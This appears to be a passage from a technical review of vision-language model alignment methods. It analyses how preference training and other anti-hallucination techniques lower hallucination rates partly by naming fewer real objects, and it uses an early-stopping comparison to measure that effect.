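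Another reason for caution comes from an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with each part of the score separately. The base model averaged 66.6 across their benchmarks, the version that used only the model's probability 68.5, the version that used only CLIP 67.5, and the version that used both 72.4. If CLIP dominated as heavily as the published weights imply, the combined version should have scored close to the CLIP version. The actual code may scale the parts differently, or small differences in score may matter more than they appear to. Either way, the formulas don't show whether CSR rewards or discourages omission overall.

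### A gate that omission passes for free

OSCAR, the method in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, also works sentence by sentence. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries several continuations of a caption, scores them and explores the promising ones further. OSCAR gives each new sentence two rewards.

The first is the model's own check of whether the sentence mentions objects that are not in the image. The reward r_proc is the probability that the model, given the image and the sentence, assigns to the answer "No".

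For the second reward, the model completes the caption and a program matches the nouns to COCO's object categories. If the caption names any category that COCO's annotators did not mark in the photograph, the reward is zero. Otherwise the model rates the caption from 0 to 10 for logical consistency, fluency and redundancy. Let O(y) be the categories in the caption, O_gt the annotated ones and q(y) the rating. Then

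$$r_{\text{out}}(y) = \begin{cases} q(y)/10 & \text{if } O(y) \subseteq O_{\text{gt}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the value of a sentence is r_proc + r_out.

A caption meets the condition if every object it names is in the annotations, even if it leaves out other annotated objects. A caption that mentions only the dog passes, and so does one that mentions no COCO object. The quality rating may discourage repetitive padding, but it gives no credit for naming another object.

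A single false object reduces the second reward to zero, so the gate strongly favours captions that mention fewer objects. At the 10 percent risk per object assumed earlier, a caption with five objects passes 59 percent of the time and one with ten passes 35 percent of the time. If the model rates both captions 8 out of 10, their expected rewards are 0.47 and 0.28. The longer caption would have the higher expected reward only if the shorter one's rating fell below 4.7. Missing annotations strengthen this effect, because mentioning a real cup that the annotators overlooked also reduces the reward to zero.

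The gate also means that OSCAR relies on outside supervision. People, not the model, supplied the COCO annotations, and tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B show how much they matter. After one round of training, the share of captions with a hallucinated object changed as follows:

| Rewards used with tree search | CHAIRs |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49.0% |
| Model's own check | 45.6% |
| Gated reward | 44.0% |
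| Both | 32.0% |

The model's own check accounted for only 3.4 points of the full method's 17-point improvement. OSCAR's success is therefore weak evidence of what a model can achieve by judging itself. The full method also lost some coverage in this round (AMBER's Cover fell from 49.6 to 46.0 percent), but the breakdown doesn't show which reward caused the loss.

A further experiment tested the effect of the selected captions without the DPO loss. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to imitate 10,000 captions that OSCAR had preferred, without showing it any rejected ones. The share of AMBER responses with a hallucination fell from 31.2 to 15.4 percent. When the model instead imitated captions it had written without this selection, the share fell only to 30.6 percent. Imitating the selected captions was therefore enough to reduce hallucination. The comparison covers only hallucination, so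 it is unclear whether the reduction came partly from naming fewer real objects.

### The same pressure without self-judgement

CHAIR-DPO, the method of Compagnoni and colleagues, removes self-judgement. The model writes two responses, and DETR, a separate object detector, lists the objects in the image. The response with the lower CHAIRi is preferred. The team dropped ties, leaving about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

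CHAIR-DPO treats the example of 10 and 5 claims differently from RLAIF-V because CHAIRi is a share. In the table below, each claim names one object, each object appears once, and the judge, detector and annotations are all correct.

| Real objects named | False objects named | RLAIF-V score | CHAIRi | OSCAR's gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | −2 | 20% | Fails |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 20% | Fails |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0% | Passes |
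| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | Passes |

The first two captions have the same CHAIRi score, so CHAIR-DPO would discard the pair, while RLAIF-V uses it to favour the shorter caption. In the last two rows, all three rules treat a caption with eight real objects the same as a caption with one, so none of them favours leaving out an object that is certainly real.

A model has an incentive to omit objects it is unsure about. If it is unsure about a spoon, leaving it out avoids a possible error and loses little or nothing if the spoon was there. Under CHAIRi, mentioning a real object helps a caption that also contains a false one, because the error becomes a smaller share of all object mentions. But mentioning the dog again helps just as much as mentioning the spoon for the first time, and is safer.

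The detector also makes errors. If it misses the spoon, a correct mention of the spoon counts as a hallucination. It is likely to miss small and half-hidden objects, so CHAIR-DPO can discourage the same details as a self-judging model with poor visual recognition. Lee found that CHAIR-DPO had lower recall than any of the other three aligned models, which shows that coverage can fall substantially without self-judgement.

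Compagnoni and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that stronger training on such preferences reduces coverage. Lowering β, which lets the model move further from its reference, from 0.5 to 0.2 on the same pairs reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER from 3.8 to 3.0 percent and its Cover from 48.7 to 46.6 percent. At a β of 0.5, dropping tied pairs similarly reduced the hallucination rate from 4.4 to 3.8 percent and Cover from 50.1 to 48.7 percent. The pattern was less regular for LLaVA-MORE-8B, a related model with a newer language model. Its Cover fell from 50.7 to 49.4 percent when β went from 0.5 to 0.3, then rose slightly to 49.7 percent at 0.2.

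The rejected answers in the POVID training set, by comparison, are correct answers with mistakes inserted, so they contain extra errors without requiring the preferred answers to leave anything out. Lee found that a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained this way did not lose recall, but its CHAIRi improved by only 0.72 points. This result fits the idea that the content of the pairs matters, but the improvement is too small to show that such pairs would preserve detail in a model that hallucinates much less.

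### Length bias in DPO

DPO can introduce a bias of its own, separate from the rule that chose the pairs. Researchers call the quantity that its loss compares between two responses the implicit reward, because it can also serve as a score for new responses. For a response y with T tokens, it is

$$r(y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

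Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q* that DPO can be derived one token at a time, so the sum also assigns credit to individual tokens. But the sum depends on the caption's length as well. If two captions both average +0.05 per token, one with 80 tokens scores 4β and one with 120 scores 6β, so the longer caption ranks higher. If both average −0.05, they score −4β and −6β, and the shorter caption ranks higher.

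Most research on this bias concerns text-only chat, where it usually favours long answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that models trained with DPO on two sets of human preferences exploited length across a range of settings. When *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used the implicit reward to choose new training pairs, the winning responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. With a length penalty, they were on average 21 characters shorter. Training on the uncorrected pairs would make the model still more verbose.

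Part of the bias comes from the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that DPO encourages verbosity if the preferred responses are consistently longer. RLAIF-V uses a length filter to guard against the reverse, where consistently shorter preferred responses encourage brevity.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that the DPO loss adds a length bias separate from any in the data. They split a set of text preferences by whether the preferred response was longer or shorter than the rejected one. In their analysis, DPO overestimates the reward when the preferred response is longer and underestimates it when it is shorter. If this carries over to image descriptions, the loss may partly counteract a scoring rule that favours short captions.

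Yu and colleagues, however, found a bias towards short responses in image descriptions. After training, RLAIF-V can use the implicit reward to choose among several responses to the same prompt. In one test, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote 64 responses per prompt and the reward from the 12B model selected one. The selected responses were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples. Yu and colleagues then divided the reward by the number of tokens:

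$$r_{\text{norm}}(y) = \frac{\beta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

With this change, the selected responses were 3.9 words longer than ordinary samples. The candidates came from the same model and only the score changed, so the comparison directly measures how the scoring rule affects which responses are selected. Negative averages would explain the original preference for short responses. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues found that implicit rewards can decline during training, depending on the reference model, but it is an inference that this happened in RLAIF-V.

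RLAIF-V applies the correction only when choosing among finished responses, but still trains with the ordinary sum. *Limite 1B* (2026), a language model's technical report, describes using the average in the DPO loss itself, so that the gap between two responses no longer grows with the number of tokens. Penalising length is less reliable. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that a penalty shortened responses in earlier experiments with text models, but length still explained 19 to 37 percent of the variation in implicit reward in 11 of 12 settings.

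Even a perfect correction for length would not control for the number of objects a caption mentions. When the score is averaged per token, a doubtful object name can lower it, but safe words around the name reduce that effect. A caption that describes at length a few objects that are not in doubt could therefore still score well. Matching the preferred and rejected captions on coverage would address this more directly than matching them on length, and Lee suggests testing such pairs in future training.

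## How many fewer objects do aligned models name?

LLaVA-1.5-7B names an average of 3.2 kinds of object in a caption for a COCO photograph. Three of the four aligned versions that Lee tested name 2.1 or 2.2 kinds, and the fourth names 2.8. Most of the objects they left out were hallucinated, but more than a third were in the photographs.

### Four aligned models, one prompt

RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR use the scoring rules described above. The fourth, HA-DPO, learned from preference pairs that GPT-4 helped write. All four used feedback from outside the model being trained. CSR used the least, with CLIP as its only outside scorer.

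Every model received the instruction "Please describe this image in detail." and wrote its caption by greedy decoding, with a limit of 512 tokens. Lee used 500 COCO photographs, AMBER's 1,004 images and a held-out set of 500 other COCO photographs. The results on the first 500 were:

| | CHAIRi | Distinct-object hallucination rate | Recall | Words | Kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (base) | 14.39% | 26.4% | 80.5% | 89.7 | 3.2 |
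| RLAIF-V | 3.39% | 7.4% | 68.4% | 93.4 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.90% | 7.3% | 65.1% | 77.6 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.49% | 11.4% | 66.0% | 75.1 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.07% | 21.5% | 76.2% | 83.5 | 2.8 |

CHAIR-DPO and CSR write about 15 percent fewer words than the base model but name about a third fewer kinds of object. RLAIF-V also names about a third fewer kinds, but its descriptions are no shorter than the base model's. For one photograph, the base model wrote 99 words and correctly named a truck, but it also named a car, a fire hydrant and a traffic light that were not there. RLAIF-V wrote 82 words about the same photograph and named no COCO objects.

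The held-out photographs gave almost the same result. Recall was 80.1 percent for the base model, 66.4 for RLAIF-V, 64.6 for CHAIR-DPO, 64.7 for CSR and 76.3 for HA-DPO.

The losses were smaller on AMBER, where Cover fell from 51.8 percent to 50.0 for RLAIF-V, 49.8 for HA-DPO, 46.6 for CHAIR-DPO and 45.1 for CSR. RLAIF-V lost 15 percent of its coverage on COCO but less than 4 percent on AMBER. This may be because AMBER also counts background objects, which a model trained to avoid hallucination can still mention with little risk of error. The choice of benchmark can greatly change how complete a model's descriptions appear.

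### Real and false objects lost

Lee's averages also show roughly how many of the missing objects were real. Multiplying the number of kinds per caption by the distinct-object hallucination rate gives the false ones, and the rest are real. For every 100 captions, this works out as follows:

| | Real objects named | False objects named | Real objects lost | False objects removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
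| LLaVA-1.5-7B (base) | 236 | 85 | | |
| RLAIF-V | 200 | 16 | 36 | 69 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 191 | 15 | 45 | 70 |
| CSR | 192 | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| HA-DPO | 222 | 61 | 14 | 24 |

These are net changes, since an aligned model may also name a few objects that the base model missed. RLAIF-V removed almost two false objects for every real one it lost, and CSR removed about 1.4.

The aligned models did not drop objects at random. About a quarter of the objects the base model names are not in the image, so random omission would have removed about three real objects for each false one. However, a model can drop mostly doubtful objects without becoming better at recognizing what is in an image.

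### No clear gain in F1

Whether removing 69 false objects is worth losing 36 real ones depends on the reader. F1 does not clearly show whether the trade is worthwhile for any of the four models. The table shows the difference in F1 between each model and the base model, in points, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. F1 is counted on distinct objects.

| | First 500 photographs | Held-out 500 photographs |
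|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | +1.8 (−0.01 to 4.0) | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.2) |
| HA-DPO | +0.4 (−1.0 to 1.9) | +1.2 (−0.2 to 2.4) |
| CHAIR-DPO | −0.4 (−2.4 to 1.8) | −0.5 (−2.4 to 1.3) |
| CSR | −1.2 (−3.1 to 0.9) | −2.0 (−3.9 to −0.2) |

Lee calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from the same photographs. Only one of the eight intervals excludes zero, and it shows a loss. That loss could still be due to chance, because Lee did not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons. A real gain for RLAIF-V also remains possible, since its first interval only just includes zero. The distinct-object hallucination rate, however, clearly fell for all four models on both COCO and AMBER.

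Lee found no significant change in any of the four models' accuracy on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions chosen because they can't be answered without the image. Accuracy might have risen if training had improved the models' vision in general. But MMStar covers mathematics and science as well as perception, so a small improvement in recognising objects might not show up in the results.

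### Models that supply their own feedback

Several teams have published AMBER results for models trained on their own feedback. Their coverage figures are hard to compare because even the unaligned LLaVA-1.5-7B scores differently from paper to paper. Fazli and colleagues report a Cover of 48.7 percent, *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* reports 49.6, and Lee reports 51.8. This three-point spread is as large as some of the drops in coverage after alignment, so comparisons need to use the base model from the same experiment.

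The cleanest test of self-judgement is Self-Rewarding, a baseline in the *Online Self-Calibration* paper. The model checks its own sentences for absent objects, as in OSCAR, but builds its captions with a simpler search. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) also compare their own method, AVES-DPO, and an earlier one, SENTINEL, with a base model they tested themselves.

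| Method | Base model | Responses with a hallucination | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31.2% → 27.5% | 49.6% → 48.2% |
| Self-Rewarding | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 30.3% → 24.6% | 50.9% → 48.3% |
| SENTINEL | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.5% → 14.6% | 50.5% → 43.7% |
| SENTINEL | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.0% → 13.2% | 51.3% → 45.3% |
| AVES-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.5% → 12.6% | 50.5% → 40.8% |
| AVES-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.0% → 17.6% | 51.3% → 40.4% |

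Coverage fell in all six cases. It fell least with Self-Rewarding, which also reduced hallucination least.

AVES-DPO lost about a fifth of its coverage even though it includes a step to prevent this. The model first corrects its caption, then adds missing details, and the enriched version becomes the preferred response. Any added detail has to pass another check, and the method discards captions that keep failing. Coverage may have fallen because this filtering favours details that are easy to verify, but Lim and colleagues did not test that explanation. They label the feedback "Self", but two object detectors and two larger Qwen3-VL models do the checking, so AVES-DPO is weak evidence about what happens when a model judges its own captions.

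*Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SIMA, a method in which LLaVA-1.5 writes two responses and chooses the better one. The model compares each response with a reference answer to judge how accurately it describes objects, relationships and attributes. It is instructed to penalise objects that are not in the reference, but none of the three criteria covers omissions. In the paper's tests, SIMA reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a hallucinated object from 50.8 to 40.9 percent. The main results don't include coverage.

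The *Online Self-Calibration* paper lists a Cover of 47.4 percent for SIMA and 49.6 for the base model. SIMA's CHAIR scores there match those its developers published, but the base model's scores differ, so at least some of the SIMA figures were probably copied from elsewhere. SIMA's Cover is still below the lowest base figure, 48.7, which suggests that SIMA does reduce Cover, though by an uncertain amount.

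STIC, from *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension* (2024), gets the preferred description from a carefully written prompt and the rejected one from a damaged image or a prompt that encourages the model to imagine objects. The model therefore never has to judge which response is better. The paper evaluates STIC mainly on seven question-answering benchmarks, where the average score of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 45.3 to 47.0 percent. STIC seems to make the model describe more and make more mistakes. In the *Online Self-Calibration* paper, its Cover is 52.1 percent, higher than the base model's, but 35.8 percent of its responses contain a hallucination, compared with 31.2 percent for the base model.

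The abstract of a more recent paper, *RLSF-V* (2026), also gives no coverage figure, though it describes competitive results on hallucination benchmarks. The method ranks a model's responses by the model's own confidence in important words such as nouns and verbs, without any outside judge. This could easily discourage the model from naming small or half-hidden objects, so a coverage figure would be especially informative.

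### The same loss in newer models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SARGO*, tested three preference-training methods on Qwen3-VL-4B, a much newer model than LLaVA-1.5. All three reduced hallucination on AMBER and all three reduced coverage:

| | Responses with a hallucination | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B (base) | 60.8% | 74.2% |
| mDPO | 44.1% | 68.8% |
| OPA-DPO | 38.5% | 66.6% |
| SymMPO | 36.5% | 66.9% |

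The larger Qwen3-VL-8B lost a similar amount with mDPO, falling from 74.7 to 68.8 percent. These methods represent preference training in general, so the results don't show how a newer model would change if it judged its own captions.

Qwen3-VL-4B's recall fell by 2.7 to 4.2 points on COCO photographs, compared with 5.4 to 7.6 points on AMBER. Lee's aligned versions of LLaVA-1.5 lost more recall on COCO than on AMBER. Qwen3-VL-4B covers far more of AMBER's objects than LLaVA-1.5 does, but no more of COCO's 80 categories. Much of its extra detail may therefore involve objects outside the COCO list, whose loss CHAIR does not measure.

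SARGO, whose reward includes coverage, lowered the share of responses with a hallucination to 36.7 percent and raised Cover to 76.2 percent, so a newer model can evidently hallucinate less without describing less.

### Exceptions among trained models

POVID, the one model in Lee's tests that kept its coverage, had a recall of 81.4 percent, against 80.5 for the base model. But the improvement in its CHAIRi was small enough to be chance, and the share of its captions with a hallucinated object rose from 47.2 to 58.0 percent. Its hallucination rate on AMBER also rose, from 7.5 to 9.8 percent. Lim and colleagues found almost no change in coverage or hallucination on AMBER. The *Online Self-Calibration* paper reports a much better AMBER hallucination rate for POVID, 5.0 percent against 7.6 for the base model, with slightly higher coverage. Lee's and Lim's tests, which used the released model directly,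 both found little improvement, so POVID is at best a doubtful exception.

*HSCR* (2025) provides a stronger counterexample. It describes a way of building preference pairs for medical models, but also tests the method on LLaVA-1.5-7B with AMBER. The share of responses with a hallucination fell from 36.4 to 25.1 percent, while Cover rose from 51.0 to 55.5 percent. In the same comparison, ordinary DPO reduced the hallucination share only to 34.5 percent and lowered Cover to 49.1 percent. Preference training can improve both measures even on an old model, at least in this one test.

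Results for mDPO are a reason to test such exceptions on more than one model. The method adds a preference between images to DPO so that the model cannot ignore the picture. With mDPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B has a published Cover of 52.4 percent, slightly higher than any of the base figures above, and only 24.5 percent of its responses contain a hallucination. But when Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B with mDPO, its coverage fell by more than five points.

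### Fewer objects without any training

Preference training is not the only way to lose detail. The six methods that Fazli and colleagues tested, none of which retrains the model, can do the same. VCD and M3ID compare the model's predictions with those it makes from altered input. AGLA and CAAC adjust its attention to the image, and CEI and AFTER edit its internal activations. The team applied each method to LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. These were the results for LLaVA-1.5 on 500 COCO photographs:

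| | Captions with a hallucinated object | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CEI | 31.0% | 68.6% |
| CAAC | 38.2% | 74.4% |
| AFTER | 39.6% | 76.5% |
| No intervention | 46.6% | 79.6% |
| VCD | 53.8% | 80.0% |
| AGLA | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| M3ID | 56.2% | 82.2% |

All three methods that reduced hallucination also reduced recall. Across the seven rows, the correlation between hallucination and recall is 0.90, compared with 0.73 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.79 for InstructBLIP. These correlations are imprecise because each model has only seven results.

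The pattern is less consistent on AMBER. The correlation between flawed responses and Cover is about 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5, close to the figure for LLaVA-NeXT, but only about 0.20 for InstructBLIP. With InstructBLIP, M3ID produced more hallucinations and lower coverage, so saying more doesn't explain every increase in hallucination.

How much detail a method removes may depend on the model. CEI and CAAC left LLaVA-NeXT's recall almost unchanged but lowered LLaVA-1.5's by 11.0 and 5.2 points, respectively. AFTER made LLaVA-NeXT's captions about 25 percent longer but lowered their recall from 64.7 to 62.9 percent, so even a method that involves no training can produce longer captions that mention fewer of the objects in an image.

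AFTER also produced the clearest exception, raising LLaVA-1.5's Cover on AMBER from 48.7 to 51.4 percent and slightly reducing hallucination. However, its settings had been fitted on AMBER data, and it lowered recall on COCO by about three points.

Fazli and colleagues used MMStar to check whether the methods improved vision more generally. Accuracy on questions about fine visual details rose by more than one percentage point in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and method, and fell in most of the others. Better vision therefore probably doesn't explain most of the reduction in hallucination.

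Other studies also find losses in coverage. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) reports that several methods for steering LLaVA-1.5 reduced both hallucination and coverage on AMBER, while VCD increased both. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the method in *SAVAA* lowered the share of flawed responses from 59.2 to 51.3 percent. It lowered coverage by only 1.5 points, much less than preference training did in *SARGO*.

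*CLOSE* (2026) counts the real objects lost when LLaVA-1.5-7B checks the objects in its own captions and removes those that fail the check. At a lenient setting, the captions lost 76 real objects and still contained 210 hallucinated ones. At the strictest setting, only 23 hallucinated objects remained, but the captions lost 425 real ones, about a third of those the model had originally named. The strictest setting therefore removed 187 more hallucinated objects than the lenient one, and 349 more real ones.

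*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* reports the opposite result for a method that also works without retraining. On AMBER, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses with a hallucination fell from 36.7 to 23.2 percent, while Cover rose from 49.4 to 53.3 percent. The gain in Cover is larger than the range of published base scores, so differences in test settings are unlikely to explain it.

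## Could the base model do as well by stopping earlier?

LLaVA-1.5-7B tends to invent objects late in a caption, so it would hallucinate less if it stopped sooner. Stopping sooner might therefore achieve part of the aligned models' improvement without preference training.

### Training a model to stop

Yue and colleagues trained models to end their descriptions sooner in 2024, using ordinary training descriptions and no preference pairs. Standard training makes a model less likely to stop wherever a training description continues. The team removed this pressure by leaving the end-of-sequence token out of the calculation at those points:

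$$p_y = \frac{\exp(z_y)}{\sum_{j \in V,\; j \neq \text{EOS}} \exp(z_j)}$$

Here z_j is the score the model gives token j before it converts scores into probabilities, y is the correct next token, V is the vocabulary and EOS is the end token. The end token's score does not appear in the formula, so the update does not directly push it down. At the end of a description, standard training still applies and the model learns to stop.

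The run described earlier, which lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRs by about a quarter, used LLaVA's full instruction data. Most of the team's experiments used only 23,000 detailed descriptions:

| | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0% → 40.2% | 15.4% → 12.3% | 77.1% → 75.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.2% → 36.8% | 13.0% → 11.4% | 77.3% → 75.3% |
| LLaVA-7B (the original version) | 35.4% → 27.0% | 13.8% → 13.2% | 64.8% → 57.1% |
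| MiniGPT-v2 | 38.0% → 27.0% | 11.1% → 9.8% | 66.3% → 66.6% |

The two LLaVA-1.5 models lost 1.4 and 2.0 points of recall, which are relative drops of 1.8 and 2.6 percent. The original LLaVA lost much more recall for a small improvement in CHAIRi, while MiniGPT-v2 lost none. As a control, the team continued training LLaVA-1.5-7B in the standard way. Its hallucination rate stayed near the original level, so the improvement came from the treatment of the end token, not the extra training.

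Stopping sooner was also fairly selective. Of the objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B named before this training but not after it, about 72 percent were hallucinated. For Lee's four aligned models, the net figures are 58 to 66 percent, calculated from the averages in the previous section. But three of those models dropped many more objects, and larger cuts are likely to remove more real ones.

Yue and colleagues also tried two ways of shortening captions without training. One kept the same percentage of words from every caption, and the other adjusted the end token's score with a length penalty. Both reduced hallucination, but either by less than the training did or with a greater loss of recall. This is probably because the best place to stop depends on the photograph. A model runs out of recognisable objects sooner on an empty beach than in a crowded market, and keeping a fixed percentage of words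 doesn't account for that difference. Zheng and colleagues found that a model's attention concentrates on the relevant part of the image when it names a real object, but is scattered when it names an invented one.

The cost in recall can be much higher than in the original experiments. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, applied the same method for two rounds through the training data instead of one. They compared it with standard training on the same data:

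| | Training data | CHAIRs | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Detailed descriptions | 54.2% → 30.2% | 78.3% → 69.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Full instruction data | 57.0% → 24.4% | 78.7% → 66.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Detailed descriptions | 54.6% → 39.4% | 77.3% → 71.9% |
| PaliGemma-3B | Detailed descriptions | 51.0% → 15.8% | 76.3% → 56.1% |
| Bunny-8B | A different set of detailed descriptions | 44.4% → 40.8% | 74.4% → 74.5% |

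Shen and colleagues left all of these results except Bunny-8B's out of their comparison of methods because the captions were so much shorter that they considered it unfair. The excluded results show that a model can cut its hallucination rate by more than half just by learning to stop earlier, though PaliGemma-3B lost a quarter of its recall in doing so.

Stopping earlier has a similar effect without training. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (2025) describes a method that strengthens the image's influence on each word, then adds a rule that ends the description when the image would have little influence on what follows. In LLaVA-1.5, strengthening the image's influence lowered CHAIRs from 48.8 to 46.2 percent and raised recall from 78.6 to 79.4 percent. Adding the stopping rule lowered CHAIRs to 41.0 percent and recall to 77.3 percent. CHAIRi fell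 from 13.4 to 11.3 percent before the stopping rule was added, and only to 10.9 percent afterward. The stopping rule also lowered recall by two to three points in InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2.

### The early-stopping curve

These experiments show that a model can hallucinate less by stopping sooner, but they don't measure how much of an aligned model's improvement this could explain. To measure that, Lee made the base model stop sooner until it covered as many objects as the aligned model.

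At every step, the test adds a constant b to the end token's score and leaves all other scores unchanged. The scores are logarithmic, so if the base model gives the most probable next word a probability of 60 percent and the end token 10 percent after its third sentence, the gap between their scores is log(0.60/0.10), or about 1.8. The caption then continues if b is 1.5 and ends if b is 2. Each value of b gives a set of captions with its own hallucination rate and coverage, and plotting these two measures against each other for all values of b gives the early-stopping curve.

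Generating every caption again for each value of b would be slow, but greedy decoding makes this unnecessary. Let ℓₜ(EOS) be the log-probability of the end token at step t of the ordinary caption, and mₜ the highest log-probability of any other token. For any b of zero or more, the new caption is the ordinary one, cut at the first step where

$$\ell_t(\text{EOS}) + b \geq m_t$$

Before that step, the most probable word still scores higher than the end token, so the model picks the same word as it would without the constant. The text and the probabilities are therefore the same at the next step. The constant can change only where the caption ends.

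In the example, suppose the gap was 4.0 after the first sentence and 2.9 after the second. Any b from 1.8 up to 2.9 then leaves three sentences, any b from 2.9 up to 4.0 leaves two, and a larger b leaves at most one. A single pass that records the probabilities therefore gives the whole curve. Lee checked this on 16 photographs at five values of b, and every cut caption matched the one generated directly. This does not work for random sampling, where each value of b needs its own run.

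With the curve, three quantities describe an aligned model's improvement. Let H_base and H_aligned be the hallucination rates of the two models, and H_stop the rate of the base model when it stops soon enough to match the aligned model's coverage. Then

$$\text{raw gain} = H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{aligned}}$$

$$\text{gain at equal coverage} = H_{\text{stop}} - H_{\text{aligned}}$$

$$\text{stopping share} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain at equal coverage}}{\text{raw gain}}$$

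The stopping share is the percentage of the raw gain that the base model can reproduce by stopping sooner. A share above 100 percent means that the base model does better than the aligned model at the same coverage.

Lee chose b on one half of the photographs and compared the models on the other half, because a value chosen on the same photographs used for the comparison would partly fit their chance features. Lee then did the same with the halves swapped. The results combine five random splits.

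### More than half of the gain on COCO

On the first 500 COCO photographs, CHAIRi is 14.39 percent for the base model and 3.39 percent for RLAIF-V, a reduction of 11.00 points. When the base model stops early enough to bring its recall down to about RLAIF-V's 68.4 percent, its CHAIRi falls to roughly 7.65 percent. Stopping earlier therefore reproduces 6.74 of the 11.00 points, or 61 percent, and RLAIF-V remains 4.26 points better.

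The table gives the results for the three models whose recall fell substantially. Gains are in points of CHAIRi for COCO and points of AMBER's CHAIR score for AMBER, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| | Images | Raw gain | Gain at equal coverage | Stopping share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | First COCO set | 11.00 | 4.26 (2.62 to 6.08) | 61% |
| | Held-out COCO set | 11.86 | 4.99 (3.53 to 6.43) | 58% |
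| | AMBER | 4.46 | 3.58 (2.57 to 4.57) | 20% |
| CHAIR-DPO | First COCO set | 10.49 | 2.39 (0.97 to 4.13) | 77% |
| | Held-out COCO set | 11.84 | 4.61 (3.10 to 6.11) | 61% |
| | AMBER | 4.39 | 1.56 (0.92 to 2.30) | 64% |
| CSR | First COCO set | 8.90 | 1.28 (−0.03 to 2.75) | 86% |
| | Held-out COCO set | 9.62 | 2.46 (1.10 to 3.58) | 74% |
| | AMBER | 3.09 | −0.10 (−0.70 to 0.55) | 103% |

On COCO, stopping the base model earlier reproduces more than half of every raw gain, though the exact shares are less certain. CHAIR-DPO's share is 77 percent on one random set of photographs and 61 percent on a second set from the same collection, and the intervals for the first set are 26 to 28 percentage points wide. For CSR on the first set, the interval for the gain at equal coverage just includes zero. It just excludes zero when the base model processes the photographs in batches of 16 instead of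 32, which changes its choice between a few nearly tied words.

The models differ more clearly on AMBER. RLAIF-V lost only 1.8 points of coverage there, so the base model can match its coverage by stopping only slightly earlier, and most of RLAIF-V's gain remains. CSR has no advantage left over the base model when their coverage is matched.

HA-DPO's raw gain on the first COCO set was only 2.32 points. Dividing by such a small number makes the share almost meaningless, and its interval runs from −432 to 897 percent. HA-DPO's gain at equal coverage could be zero on all three image sets.

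Comparing models at equal coverage can also change which one looks better. On the first COCO set, the raw gains of RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO are too close to tell apart. At equal coverage, RLAIF-V's gain is 1.87 points larger than CHAIR-DPO's, with an interval from 0.27 to 3.36.

Even the remaining gains may be partly due to repetition, since the aligned models still repeat objects more often at equal recall. Multiplying the average number of mentions by CHAIRi gives the number of false mentions, which repeating real objects does not reduce:

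| At equal recall, first COCO set | False mentions per 100 captions | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 19 | 14.8% |
| Base model, stopped to match RLAIF-V | 35 | 22.4% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 23 | 14.0% |
| Base model, stopped to match CHAIR-DPO | 26 | 18.6% |
| CSR | 34 | 21.0% |
| Base model, stopped to match CSR | 29 | 20.0% |

RLAIF-V makes about half as many false mentions as the base model at the same recall, so repetition does not explain its advantage. CSR makes slightly more false mentions than the base model. Its remaining gain in CHAIRi on these photographs seems to come from mentioning real objects more often. But these counts have no intervals, and the differences for CHAIR-DPO and CSR are small.

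### Why matching length misses the effect

Lee repeated the test, this time stopping the base model early enough to match the aligned model's word count instead of its coverage. On the first COCO set, this reproduced only 14 percent of the gain for CHAIR-DPO, 22 percent for CSR and 24 percent for HA-DPO. The share for RLAIF-V was zero because its captions are longer than the base model's, so there was nothing to shorten. On AMBER, the shares ranged from 0 to 19 percent.

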